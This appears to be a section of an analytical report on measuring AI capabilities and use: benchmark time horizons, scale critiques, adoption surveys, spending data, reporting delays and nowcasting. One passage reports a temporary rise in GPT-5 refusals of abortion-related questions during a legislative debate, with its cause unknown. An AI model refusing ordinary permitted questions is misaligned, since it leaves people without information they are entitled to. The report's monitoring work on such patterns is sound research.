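The team fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and older ones, and a third allowed a break at any date. The other five curved upwards by different amounts. The most sharply curved was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

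The team first fitted each curve to only the early data, such as the capability index up to June 2024, and used it to predict later results. They then added one more result, refitted the curves, and repeated this until the data ran out. The main score was the average error over the six months after each fit. The team also filled in daily values between releases, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress, and reached the same conclusions.

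On three of the four measures, the separate lines for reasoning and older models predicted best overall. Scores jumped when reasoning models arrived in 2024, then rose two to three times as fast as before. But several of the upward-bending curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not say exactly how fast progress had become or whether it would keep accelerating.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, as a single straight line predicted its results best. In this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The series also contains only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

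Three out of four is weaker evidence than it seems because the three measures overlap. FrontierMath contributes to both the capability index and the mathematics index, and all three measures mainly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers. The test provides good evidence that progress on such work sped up in 2024, but little evidence about work that is harder to check.

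### Do the scales have equal units?

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI has equal units. The Celsius scale does, because a rise from 10 to 11 degrees is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20 to 21. Someone who gets six out of ten on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but not 50 percent better. If the units are unequal, a chart can show which model is better but not whether progress is speeding up.

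How much progress a longer time horizon represents depends on the scale used. If each hour represented the same amount of capability, the seven hours that Opus 4.6 gained over Opus 4.5 would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. On a logarithmic scale, the same gain is a little more than one doubling among many. The results are the same either way, so they can't show which scale is right.

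The Epoch Capabilities Index does not measure capability in hours, but it depends on an assumed curve. Its formula counts a rise from 27 to 50 percent on a benchmark as one unit and a rise from 50 to 88 percent as two, for every benchmark with the same slope. Other curves can fit the scores equally well but would give different units. Lewis concedes that using another curve would change the overall picture only slightly, since a model's index score correlates at about 0.97 with its rank.

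Lewis is more worried about the benchmarks themselves. Their designers aim for questions that separate the current models from the next ones, so the scale changes along with the thing it measures. If AI progress slowed while designers made benchmarks sensitive to ever smaller differences, the index could keep rising at the same speed. The formula can distinguish this from steady progress only if every benchmark has the same shape of curve, which is doubtful. Lewis thinks a shared artefact of this kind might explain why both the index and METR's horizon appeared to accelerate in 2024.

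The best reply is that many questions about AI can be answered without equal units of capability. For example, "How soon will models complete tasks that take a person a month?" is about tasks and hours, and hours do have equal units. Nguyen and Fithian regard this link to something outside the test as the key idea of the time horizon. They also gave analysts a way to check part of the objection, by showing where a tenfold increase in time means a small increase in difficulty for AI and where it means a large one. However, their check assumes that the tasks represent real work and that human time means the same thing for all of them, which Lewis would not accept.

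The objection to the finding of acceleration is also weaker if the change was sudden. Stretching a scale smoothly can turn a straight line into a curve, but it can't create or remove a sharp corner. If scores rose twice as fast just after some date as just before it, they would still do so on any smoothly stretched version of the scale. It is uncertain whether there was a sharp corner in 2024, because some smooth curves predicted Epoch AI's data nearly as well as one with a corner. And if the benchmarks changed at the same time as the models, the change in benchmarks could have produced the corner.

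Lewis's argument therefore rules out claims such as "twice as capable" and weakens claims about gradual acceleration. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that the tasks AI can complete are getting longer.

### Benchmark horizons and real work

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which reports on work its staff had given to AI agents. In October, the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

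Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used these figures and similar ones from Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do. Naam compared 80 percent horizons, converting the newest models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons because METR had no usable readings for them. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that agents reached 80 percent reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

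Naam doesn't blame METR, which has been trying to make its tasks more realistic. Naam argues that any automatically scored benchmark favours clear-cut tasks, and that forecasters then extend its trend to messy work. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario from 2025, gives horizons more than 100 times as long as those at either company.

Part of the gap exists because the two measures count different things:

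| | METR's time horizon | OpenAI's internal figures |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Self-contained, with clear instructions | Whatever research work staff hand to agents |
| Human time | Time for a skilled newcomer to the project | Estimated time for a person to do the task |
| Success | Mostly an automatic check | Completion without human help |
| Selection | The same for every model until METR changes the suite | Changes with what staff choose to hand over |

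If OpenAI estimates how long a task would take a researcher who already knows the code, while METR times newcomers, a task that OpenAI counts as two hours might count as a full day at METR.

The choice of 80 percent also matters a lot. Some real tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as an unclear request or an idea that could never have worked. If a fifth of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed at only 80 percent of them, and an ordinary agent would have no 80 percent horizon. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum, along with the possibility that the capability index is the wrong basis for the conversion.

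The gap seems smaller at a 50 percent success rate, but it is still very large. A success rate of 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours suggests that OpenAI's internal 50 percent horizon is somewhat under three hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is about 40 hours, roughly 15 times as long. This difference fits the weak results that Hong reported for leading models on Epoch AI's own work.

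Naam also argues that progress in real work is much slower than the charts suggest, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far less between June and October than forecasters would have predicted. However, success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October, which suggests faster progress. That rise would take about two and a half doublings of the horizon if success declines with task length as gradually as in the curve METR fitted to Opus 4.6, or about one if it declines as steeply as in the invented seven-task example for METR's method. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months predicts almost two doublings over those seven months, which is within that range.

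OpenAI's figures are therefore compatible with METR's growth rate, even though the horizons are far apart. The figures can't confirm that rate, because the tasks changed along with the agents. Researchers who learn to trust an agent probably give it harder work, which would hide some of the progress. They may also stop making requests that they have learned will fail, which would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved.

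## How is the use of AI measured?

Analysts need data on AI use as a measure of exposure when they calculate rates of harm. Economists also need to know which firms and workers use AI before they can estimate its effect on output or jobs.

Errors in these figures cause errors in both kinds of estimate. If a survey counts only half of a chatbot's users, the estimated harm per user is twice the true rate. Or suppose AI raises output by 10 percent at every firm that uses it, but a quarter of the firms recorded as non-users also use it. The recorded non-users then gain 2.5 percent on average, and comparing the two groups gives an estimated effect of about 7.5 percent.

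The available figures come from official business surveys, surveys of workers, providers' usage data, and records of spending or web traffic.

### From 18 to 78 percent

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compared three American surveys from the end of 2025. The table also includes a figure from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper.

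| Survey | What the figure describes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau's business survey | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| The same survey, weighted by employment | Workers whose firms use AI | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, weighted by employment | Workers whose firms use large language models | 54% |
| The same survey, weighted by employment | Workers whose firms use any AI | 78% |

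The highest estimate of AI use is more than four times the lowest. One reason is that some estimates count all firms equally, while others weight them by employment. Suppose a town has 99 shops with five workers each and one factory with 505. If only the factory uses AI, the rate is 1 percent when firms are counted equally and 50.5 percent when they are weighted by employment. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of firms but account for 56 percent of employment, and they use AI the most.

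Most of the gap probably comes from how the survey questions are asked and who answers them, though Allen thinks the main cause is differences in samples and units of analysis. Weighting the Census survey by employment raises its figure only from 18 to 32 percent, which closes less than a quarter of the distance to 78 percent. Even in spring 2026, only 37 percent of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

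The Census Bureau originally wanted to capture only substantial use of AI, and Allen suspects that its respondents may still understand the question that way. About one in ten answer that they don't know. The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty goes instead to senior executives, who should know more about their firm's use of AI but may feel pressure to report some use.

A survey of workers should give a lower figure than a survey of firms weighted by employment. If ten people at a firm with 1,000 employees use a chatbot, the weighted firm survey counts all 1,000 and the worker survey counts ten. The gap between 54 percent in the firm survey and 41 percent in the worker survey is therefore unsurprising.

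Unsanctioned use has the opposite effect, because employees may use chatbots without their managers' knowledge. Surveys from 2023 and 2024 found a good deal of such use. Allen doubts that it still explains much, because executives themselves now report such high rates of use. That argument is weaker for the Census survey, because the person filling in the form may know less than an executive.

Allen recommends the Census figure for the share of businesses that use AI and the worker survey for the share of workers who use generative AI. The 78 percent figure is best read as an upper limit on the share of workers who have access to AI at work.

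### Official business surveys

The Census Bureau has asked about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey since September 2023. It splits a sample of 1.2 million businesses into six groups and contacts one group every two weeks, so each business is contacted every 12 weeks. In late 2025, about 20,000 businesses responded each time, roughly one in ten of those contacted.

Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Bureau's figures, shows the rate rising from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. (Even the dates need care. The 19.8 percent that the Bureau gives for 3 May appears under 19 April in this compilation, apparently because the Bureau went by when it collected the answers and the consultant by the two weeks that the firms were describing.)

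Short-term changes in the series can be misleading. In September 2025, a chart by the investment firm Apollo seemed to show AI use at large companies falling from about 14 to 12 percent. Willison (2026) repeated the analysis a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the average over six surveys had risen from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October.

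Part of the jump from 12 to 40 percent comes from a change in the survey question. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions". A restaurant that had a chatbot write its job adverts could reasonably have answered no to the first question and yes to the second. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI and Employment* that the overall rate jumped from about 10 to about 18 percent. Allen calculates that the increase was 47 percent in professional services but 159 percent in manufacturing, so no single factor could correct the older figures for every industry.

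The Bureau changed the question again in October 2026, after an executive order renamed the technology. It now asks whether firms use "Super Intelligence or SI", adds that this was formerly called AI, and gives new examples, such as pricing and forecasting. In the first two surveys with the new wording, the rate was 24.2 and 25.0 percent. It had been rising by about half a percentage point per survey since July, so the first result was almost a point below the trend. But the rate had fallen by 1.4 points between two surveys in early 2026 without any change of wording, so the effect of the new term is still unclear. The Bureau could measure this effect by asking half of the firms the old question.

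Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, runs a yearly survey of businesses with at least ten employees. Its figures allow comparisons between European countries but can't show changes within a year. They are also hard to compare with the American rate, because about 57 percent of US firms have fewer than five employees.

Commercial surveys often report much higher rates. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 36 percent of those respondents worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Stanford HAI's rate of 88 percent for 2025 also describes surveyed organisations rather than all firms.

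### Surveys of workers

The Real-Time Population Survey has measured Americans' use of generative AI every quarter since August 2024. Between November 2024 and November 2025, the share of workers who used it for work rose from 31 to 41 percent. About half the population used it outside work.

Such surveys can cover use of any company's product, including free accounts that don't appear in an employer's spending records. But they depend on what people remember and recognise. For example, someone whose email program suggests replies may not think of this as generative AI.

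Surveys can also show how often people use AI, which an adoption rate doesn't measure. Only 12 percent of workers had used it daily in the week before the November survey. Executives don't seem to be heavy users either. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

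### What providers can see

AI companies have records of what people type, so they can measure use without relying on users' memory. The Anthropic Economic Index is the best-known regular publication based on these records. To protect privacy, Anthropic has its model, Claude, answer fixed questions about anonymised transcripts, so that analysts can work with totals instead of reading the conversations. In January, Anthropic (2026) used this method to estimate, for example, how complex each task was, whether Claude succeeded, and whether the person wanted help with work, study or private life. Software also groups similar requests and matches tasks to occupations, which makes the data useful for occupational exposure scores.

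OpenAI's studies of ChatGPT also rely on automated classification. Microsoft estimates the share of each country's population that uses AI by adjusting records from its own products for differences in market share and internet access.

Until 2026, each edition of Anthropic's index described a single week. The March edition, for example, covered 5 to 12 February. In June, Anthropic switched to sampling conversations every day. The daily samples showed that personal use makes up about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A sample from that week alone would have greatly overstated how much people use AI for tax advice.

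What counts as one use is also changing. The median chat that produces a blog post or article involves 13 rounds of conversation, while the median session that produces one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contains a single human prompt. Counting prompts would therefore make someone who delegates the whole task to an agent appear to use AI less than someone who works through it in a chat.

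Usage data cover only a provider's own customers, and Claude's users are not typical of the workforce. Anthropic linked the records of about 9,700 users to a survey and found that roughly 30 percent worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American workers. Only 12 percent of the surveyed users were women. Users' tasks also don't reliably indicate their occupations. Managers made up 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4 percent of sessions, probably because managers use Claude for other things.

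The index is incomplete even for Claude. It covers Anthropic's consumer app and business traffic that comes directly to Anthropic, but not business use of Claude through another company's cloud service.

Outsiders can't check the labels, because they can't see the conversations. Small errors matter most for rare uses. Suppose that 2 percent of conversations are about medical symptoms. A classifier recognises 90 percent of these but also wrongly applies the label to 3 percent of all other conversations. The published share would be:

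0.90 × 2% + 0.03 × 98% = 4.7%

That is more than double the true share. If the true share then doubled to 4 percent, the published one would rise only to 6.5 percent, an increase of 37 percent instead of 100. Someone who knew both error rates could correct for them:

true share = (published share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

To estimate those rates, outsiders would need a sample of conversations labeled by people. They would need a new sample whenever the company changed the classifier, since a new model may sort the same conversations differently. Anthropic expects that accurate classification will continue to need adjustment. Few laws require providers to share the data needed for these estimates.

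### What businesses pay for

Spending records show what firms buy, regardless of what they say in surveys. Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company, publishes a monthly index based on its customers' payments. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8 percent of those customers paid for AI in October 2026.

Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026) compares its AI adoption figure for March, 50.4 percent, with the Census Bureau's 18.9 percent. It acknowledges that Ramp's customers are keener on technology than the typical business, but argues that actual adoption is probably higher than 50.4 percent because Ramp's records miss free tools and employees' personal accounts. This is a good argument about Ramp's customers, but not about American businesses in general. Yet the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more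 than half of all businesses pay for AI, and links to a data series that covers only "Ramp businesses".

The trends in the two sources match more closely, at least in percentage points. Between March and October, Ramp's rate rose by 6.4 points and the Census rate by about 5 to 6. Relative to their March levels, however, the Census rate grew by around 30 percent and Ramp's by 13 percent.

The share of firms that pay for AI is also a poor measure of how much they use it. The median firm on Ramp spends $16.32 per employee per month, while the top 1 percent spend a median of $10,200 and account for 80 percent of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. A thousand small firms could therefore start paying for a chatbot without visibly changing the total.

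Spending can also stay nearly flat while use grows quickly, because prices are falling. In October, customers' spending on tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, rose by 2.1 percent for OpenAI and 0.5 percent for Anthropic. The average price per token fell by 21 percent over about a month. If total spending on tokens rose by 1 percent, businesses bought roughly 28 percent more of them. Token counts are also an inconsistent measure of useful work. Anthropic found that conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as conversations about statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much.

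Researchers can use Ramp's data to answer some questions that surveys can't. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) shows that businesses' token use is steady from Monday to Friday and drops sharply at weekends. This is good evidence that agents working around the clock don't yet account for most use. It is weaker evidence that people closely supervise the work, because agents that people start on a weekday morning and ignore until the evening would also produce this pattern.

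Like the official surveys, the index has had breaks. In April 2026, 34.4 percent of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic and 32.3 percent paid OpenAI, the basis for the headline of Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Ramp then changed its method to capture more spending by large companies. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* put Anthropic at 41 percent, up 2.5 points in a month, and OpenAI at 39.5 percent, down 0.1. Comparing the two releases directly would suggest that OpenAI gained seven points, although its share had just fallen slightly under the new method. If both monthly changes use the new method, OpenAI was still about a point ahead the month before, and the April headline may have been premature.

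Figures for recent months can also change. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported that spending per employee among the top 1 percent fell by 9.7 percent in August, to $7,205. But late transactions had just raised the July figure from about $7,400 to $8,000. Compared with the original July figure, the fall would have been less than 3 percent.

Web traffic is another outside source. Companies such as Similarweb estimate how many visits each website receives, which gives a rough idea of competing chatbots' market shares. Mengesha and colleagues used such a share to estimate chatbot use. But website visits don't include use through phone apps or software that calls a model directly, so this method works better for consumer chatbots than for coding agents.

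### More code, few more releases

Even perfect data on AI use would not measure what people gain from it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. The study combined the developers' public activity with Microsoft's internal records of who used which AI tools.

Many developers who appear not to use AI probably use it privately, so the team matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. Other changes during that year could have affected the results. As a check, the team ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI, and found no difference in trends before adoption.

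The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

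Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues explain this by the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, this gives:

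output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and review both start at 1, so does output. Tripling the amount of code raises output to 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26, unless people reviewed more or AI did some of the reviewing.

The team then looked at four software marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, somewhat on Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

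## How late do the data arrive, and can the delay be corrected?

The delay between a change in AI and a reliable figure about it can have five parts. Testers need time to evaluate a new model after its release. After people adopt the model, its effects on their work or health take time to build up. If it causes harm, days or years may pass before anyone records the event. Statistical offices need time to turn the answers they collect into published figures, and they often revise those figures later.

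More funding can shorten some of these delays, and statistical methods can correct for others, but neither helps with the delay between the adoption of AI and its effects. If a new model leads a call centre to cut 50 jobs next spring, a survey this winter cannot count those losses.

METR's time horizons are a good example of the delay between a model's release and its evaluation. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate each model. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but the software or the tasks often break, and several people then have to check suspicious runs.

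The public usually waits longer than that. METR added GPT-5.3-Codex to its log 15 days after the model's release, Claude Mythos Preview after 31 days, GPT-5.4 after 36, GPT-5.2 after 55 and Gemini 3 Pro after 77. It added GPT-5 at about the time the model came out, presumably because it had tested it beforehand. In August 2026, METR still had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, both released in April. METR's series also had a half-year gap before the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, and at least a dozen major models came out during it.

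### What comes out in the meantime

A delay of a few weeks matters because companies release new models so often. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a week later, and DeepSeek released V4 the day after that, according to AI Sustained's *Issue 003* (2026). *Five Frontier Models Shipped* (codingwithroby, 2026) counts five leading models that came out or returned to the market between 1 and 16 July. In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all released models within 72 hours, according to The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026).

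The table starts from the release of Opus 4.7 on 16 April. It shows the minimum number of other major models that came out before each kind of data would have become available for that day.

| Data | Typical delay | Other major models released in that time |
|---|---|---|
| News-based incident data (AIM) | One to four days | 0 |
| METR time horizon | One to two weeks of work, up to 11 weeks in practice | 2 to 5 |
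| First monthly estimate of US jobs | About three weeks | 2 |
| Third monthly estimate of US jobs | About 11 weeks | 5 |
| Yearly benchmark revision of US jobs | 11 to 22 months | 16 by early December |
| Yearly US occupational statistics | About a year | 16 by early December |
| Academic trial | Often more than a year | 16 by early December |

The five models in the table are GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which came out on 30 June, according to Analytics Vidhya's *July 2026 AI Releases* (2026).

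Trials take so long partly because researchers have to analyse and write up the results. The Taobao experiment took place in August 2024, but the paper appeared in 2026, after several newer generations of models had come out.

The occupational statistics draw on older data than their publication delay suggests. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Overview of May 2025 Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) dates from mid-May 2026, but each edition combines six survey rounds from a three-year period. The bureau's *Technical Notes for May 2024 OEWS Estimates* give November 2021 as the earliest round in that edition, a year before ChatGPT came out. If an occupation suddenly lost 30 percent of its jobs between the fourth and fifth rounds, and all six rounds counted equally, the published figure would fall by only 10 percent.

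New kinds of work are hard to find in these statistics because the survey sorts workers by a classification from 2018. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up* warns more generally that jobs emerging from new technologies can be hard to capture in standard labour data.

### Why official figures change after publication

On 9 January 2026, official figures showed that US employers had added 584,000 jobs in 2025. That estimate was cut to 181,000 by 11 February and to 116,000 by 6 March, according to nteract's *The revision desk*. Explanations written in January for why AI had not slowed hiring more therefore relied on an estimate that fell by four fifths within two months.

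These figures come from a monthly survey of 121,000 businesses and public agencies, which covers about a third of payroll jobs, according to the Cleveland Fed's *BLS Benchmark Revisions* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* reports that the first estimate for each month uses only 10 to 16 days of data collection. In 2025, about 65 percent of participating employers on average had answered by the first estimate, and nearly 90 percent by the second and third, according to USAFacts' *Ask an Analyst*. The Bureau estimates the missing answers and replaces those estimates as the real answers arrive, as Congress's Joint Economic Committee has described.

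A larger correction comes once a year, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics compares the survey with tax records that nearly all employers have to file. In February 2026, its *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) lowered the estimate of employment in March 2025 by 862,000, or 0.5 percent. Over the previous ten years, these revisions had averaged 0.2 percent in either direction. The job gain first reported for 2025 was 584,000, less than 0.4 percent of total employment, so an error that is small relative to total employment can be larger than a year's job growth.

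Errors for single industries are often larger. In August, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) estimated the revision for March 2026 at only −79,000 jobs in total, but +87,000, or 3 percent, in the information sector, which includes software publishers and broadcasters. That error built up over the 12 months since the previous benchmark. If the monthly survey had shown information jobs falling by 3 percent over that year, the true change could have been close to zero. The Bureau won't correct the official series until February 2027, so anyone looking for effects of AI in it now is using uncorrected figures.

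The Cleveland Fed found that past benchmark revisions are correlated with future ones, so a large downward revision is a reason to expect another, but its size is harder to predict. An analyst who had expected the 2025 error to repeat would have subtracted about 860,000 jobs from the March 2026 figure, roughly 11 times the Bureau's preliminary revision.

### The false decline at the end of a series

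The Bureau knows which employers have not answered yet, but an incident tracker has no list of the incidents it is missing, so its counts for the most recent months are too low.

Suppose that 200 incidents a month eventually enter a record. Editors add 60 percent of them within the same month, 85 percent by the end of the next month, 95 percent by the end of the month after that, and the rest in the following month. On 30 November, the record looks like this:

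| | August | September | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded so far | 200 | 190 | 170 | 120 |
| Share normally recorded by this point | 100% | 95% | 85% | 60% |
| Nowcast | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

A chart of the first row would show incidents falling by 40 percent since August, although the actual number has not changed. A month later, the November figure will have risen to 170, and December will appear to have the fewest incidents.

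A nowcast, an estimate of the present value of a quantity whose data are still incomplete, corrects for this:

nowcast = incidents recorded so far / share normally recorded by this point

For November, that is 120 / 0.60 = 200.

An analyst can find the usual shares by comparing dated copies of the record. If the copy from 31 March contains 90 incidents from March and the current record contains 150, editors had recorded 60 percent of the 150 by the end of that month. This works only if the record gives both the date of each event and the date it was entered. AIM, for example, gives a November date for the June breach of an Australian health website, so its record doesn't show the delay.

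Chance alone makes a nowcast uncertain. If each of November's 200 incidents had a 60 percent chance of being recorded in time, the nowcast would usually fall between about 175 and 225. Early in the month, when that chance might be only 10 percent, the range would be about 115 to 285. Both ranges would be wider if incidents arrived in clusters, for example when one journalist uncovered ten old cases.

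The bigger danger is that reporting habits change. Suppose 200 incidents occur in a month, and an analyst divides the number recorded within the month by 0.60 because 60 percent are usually recorded by then. If a new submission form raises that share to 75 percent, the record will contain 150 incidents and the corrected estimate will be 250, a false rise of 25 percent. If the editors fall behind and record only 45 percent, the estimate will be 150. One volunteer has submitted more than half of the AI Incident Database's reports, so a long holiday for that person might be enough to cause such an error.

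Even in the much better funded jobs survey, the share of employers who answer in time for the first estimate has fallen since 2015, according to USAFacts. The Joint Economic Committee found that this share has kept falling since the start of the pandemic, while the final response rate has stayed relatively stable. If the share of reports that arrive on time fell in the same way in an incident record, nowcasts based on the shares from a few years ago would all be too low.

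Publishing a range is therefore safer. If the share recorded within the month has varied between 50 and 70 percent, 120 recorded incidents imply a total of 171 to 240. Even a perfect nowcast estimates only how many incidents will eventually be recorded, so it leaves out those that are never reported.

### Data that nobody can collect later

Late data usually arrive eventually, but some are never collected. In October 2025, a government shutdown stopped work at the Bureau of Labor Statistics for weeks. According to Erika McEntarfer, the Bureau's former head, quoted in Wiseman's *Labor Department won't release full October jobs report due to 43-day shutdown*, the Bureau could still collect October's payroll data from firms afterwards, but it could not go back and conduct the household survey, which produces the unemployment rate. The Bureau therefore has no household survey estimates for that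 month.

AI models can also be withdrawn. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it recalculated the horizons of only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its API less than five months after releasing it, and researchers could no longer test it through the API after that.

A chatbot's past answers cannot be recovered unless someone recorded them. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, a Carnegie Endowment article by Metaxa and Engler (2026), gives the example of someone who asks ChatGPT whether they can vote in their state's primary. The answer may differ from the one ChatGPT would have given a week earlier, which researchers can no longer obtain. This could matter a lot for elections, since 39 percent of US voters in a February 2026 poll were at least somewhat likely to use chatbots to learn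 about candidates or elections. Anyone who first suspects in December that chatbots misled voters in November will be too late to collect the answers needed to check.

Metaxa and Engler want researchers to ask chatbots the same questions every day or week and keep the answers. Their system, AI Watchman, does this weekly for hundreds of topics. In September 2025, AI Watchman measured a rise in the share of abortion-related prompts that GPT-5 refused to answer, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict abortion medication. The refusal rate was back to normal a week later. If the rise lasted only a week, a monthly check would have had about a one-in-four chance of catching it.

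We can't tell from the measurements why the refusals rose. OpenAI might have changed the model, its standing instructions or the filters around it, or the rise might have been coincidence. Metaxa and Engler call such results only indications of possible policy decisions, but without the weekly record, researchers would not have known there was a rise to investigate.

The main obstacle is cost. Chatbots answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, and Metaxa and Engler found that they needed to repeat each prompt 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result. If a model refuses a prompt 10 percent of the time, one attempt will usually show no refusal, and even 20 attempts may produce anything from zero to four refusals. With 300 prompts, 20 repetitions and five models, a weekly check needs about 1.6 million answers a year and a daily one about 11 million. Testing more languages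 and devices would multiply these numbers.

Even this record would be incomplete, because many chatbots now remember earlier conversations and adapt to the user. Answers to a researcher's blank account may differ from those given to someone who has discussed politics with the same chatbot for a year.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice that governments face when AI changes faster than the evidence about it. If they act early, their measures may be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave them unprepared for a serious harm or too late to prevent it.

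Publishing updates between the annual editions reduces this problem. In January 2025, when the first edition came out, the best models answered about 5 percent of Humanity's Last Exam correctly, a very hard test with questions from more than 100 fields. In the first update, later that year, Bengio and colleagues put the figure at about 25 percent. They also cite a rise in the best models' time horizon from about 40 minutes in January to more than two hours in August. An official who still relied on the January edition in the autumn would have badly underestimated what the best models could do.

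The update had much less to report about consequences. Bengio and colleagues describe the effects on the labour market as limited and the evidence on productivity as mixed. More frequent reports can't make the effects appear sooner. Early evidence about AI is therefore mostly about capabilities, and governments that act on it have to guess at the consequences.

Sometimes that guess is worth making. Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus with stronger protections because of the information it could provide about biological and other weapons. OpenAI did the same for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent because it could not rule out that they would help someone create a biological weapon. Neither company could prove that its models were dangerous, but conclusive proof might have come only from an attack.

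One argument for waiting is that early figures can be badly wrong. A government that had designed a jobs programme around the January figure for 2025 would have had to reconsider it twice by March. Withdrawing a law is also much harder than revising a statistic, and an unnecessary law may keep useful products from people until it is withdrawn.

How strong the evidence needs to be depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, L the loss from acting too late if it is, and C the cost of acting needlessly if it is not. If the only options are to act now or too late, acting now is better on average when:

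p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L)

If acting too late would do nine times as much harm as acting needlessly, action is justified once the probability that it is needed exceeds 10 percent. The threshold rises to 50 percent if the two mistakes are equally harmful. Governments rarely know these numbers, and people who disagree about AI policy often disagree in particular about how harmful acting too late would be.

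Waiting makes more sense if better data will arrive in time and could change the decision. Someone deciding whether to retrain workers from the information sector could reasonably wait for the Bureau's revision in February. But researchers who want to know what chatbots are telling voters have to record the answers now, even if they don't yet know which ones will matter.

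## How can changes in employment be attributed to AI?

Attributing a change in employment to AI requires an estimate of how many people would work in an occupation if nobody used AI, which even complete employment figures don't provide. Researchers have studied this counterfactual more for employment than for any other social effect of AI, largely because tax offices, statistical agencies and payroll companies already record who works where and what they are paid.

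No comparable economy has gone without AI, so most studies compare occupations instead. If customer-service jobs shrink while plumbing jobs grow, AI may be the reason, because a chatbot can answer a complaint but can't fix a pipe. But occupations also differ in many other ways, and much of the disagreement in this research is about whether those differences explain the results.

### Occupational exposure scores

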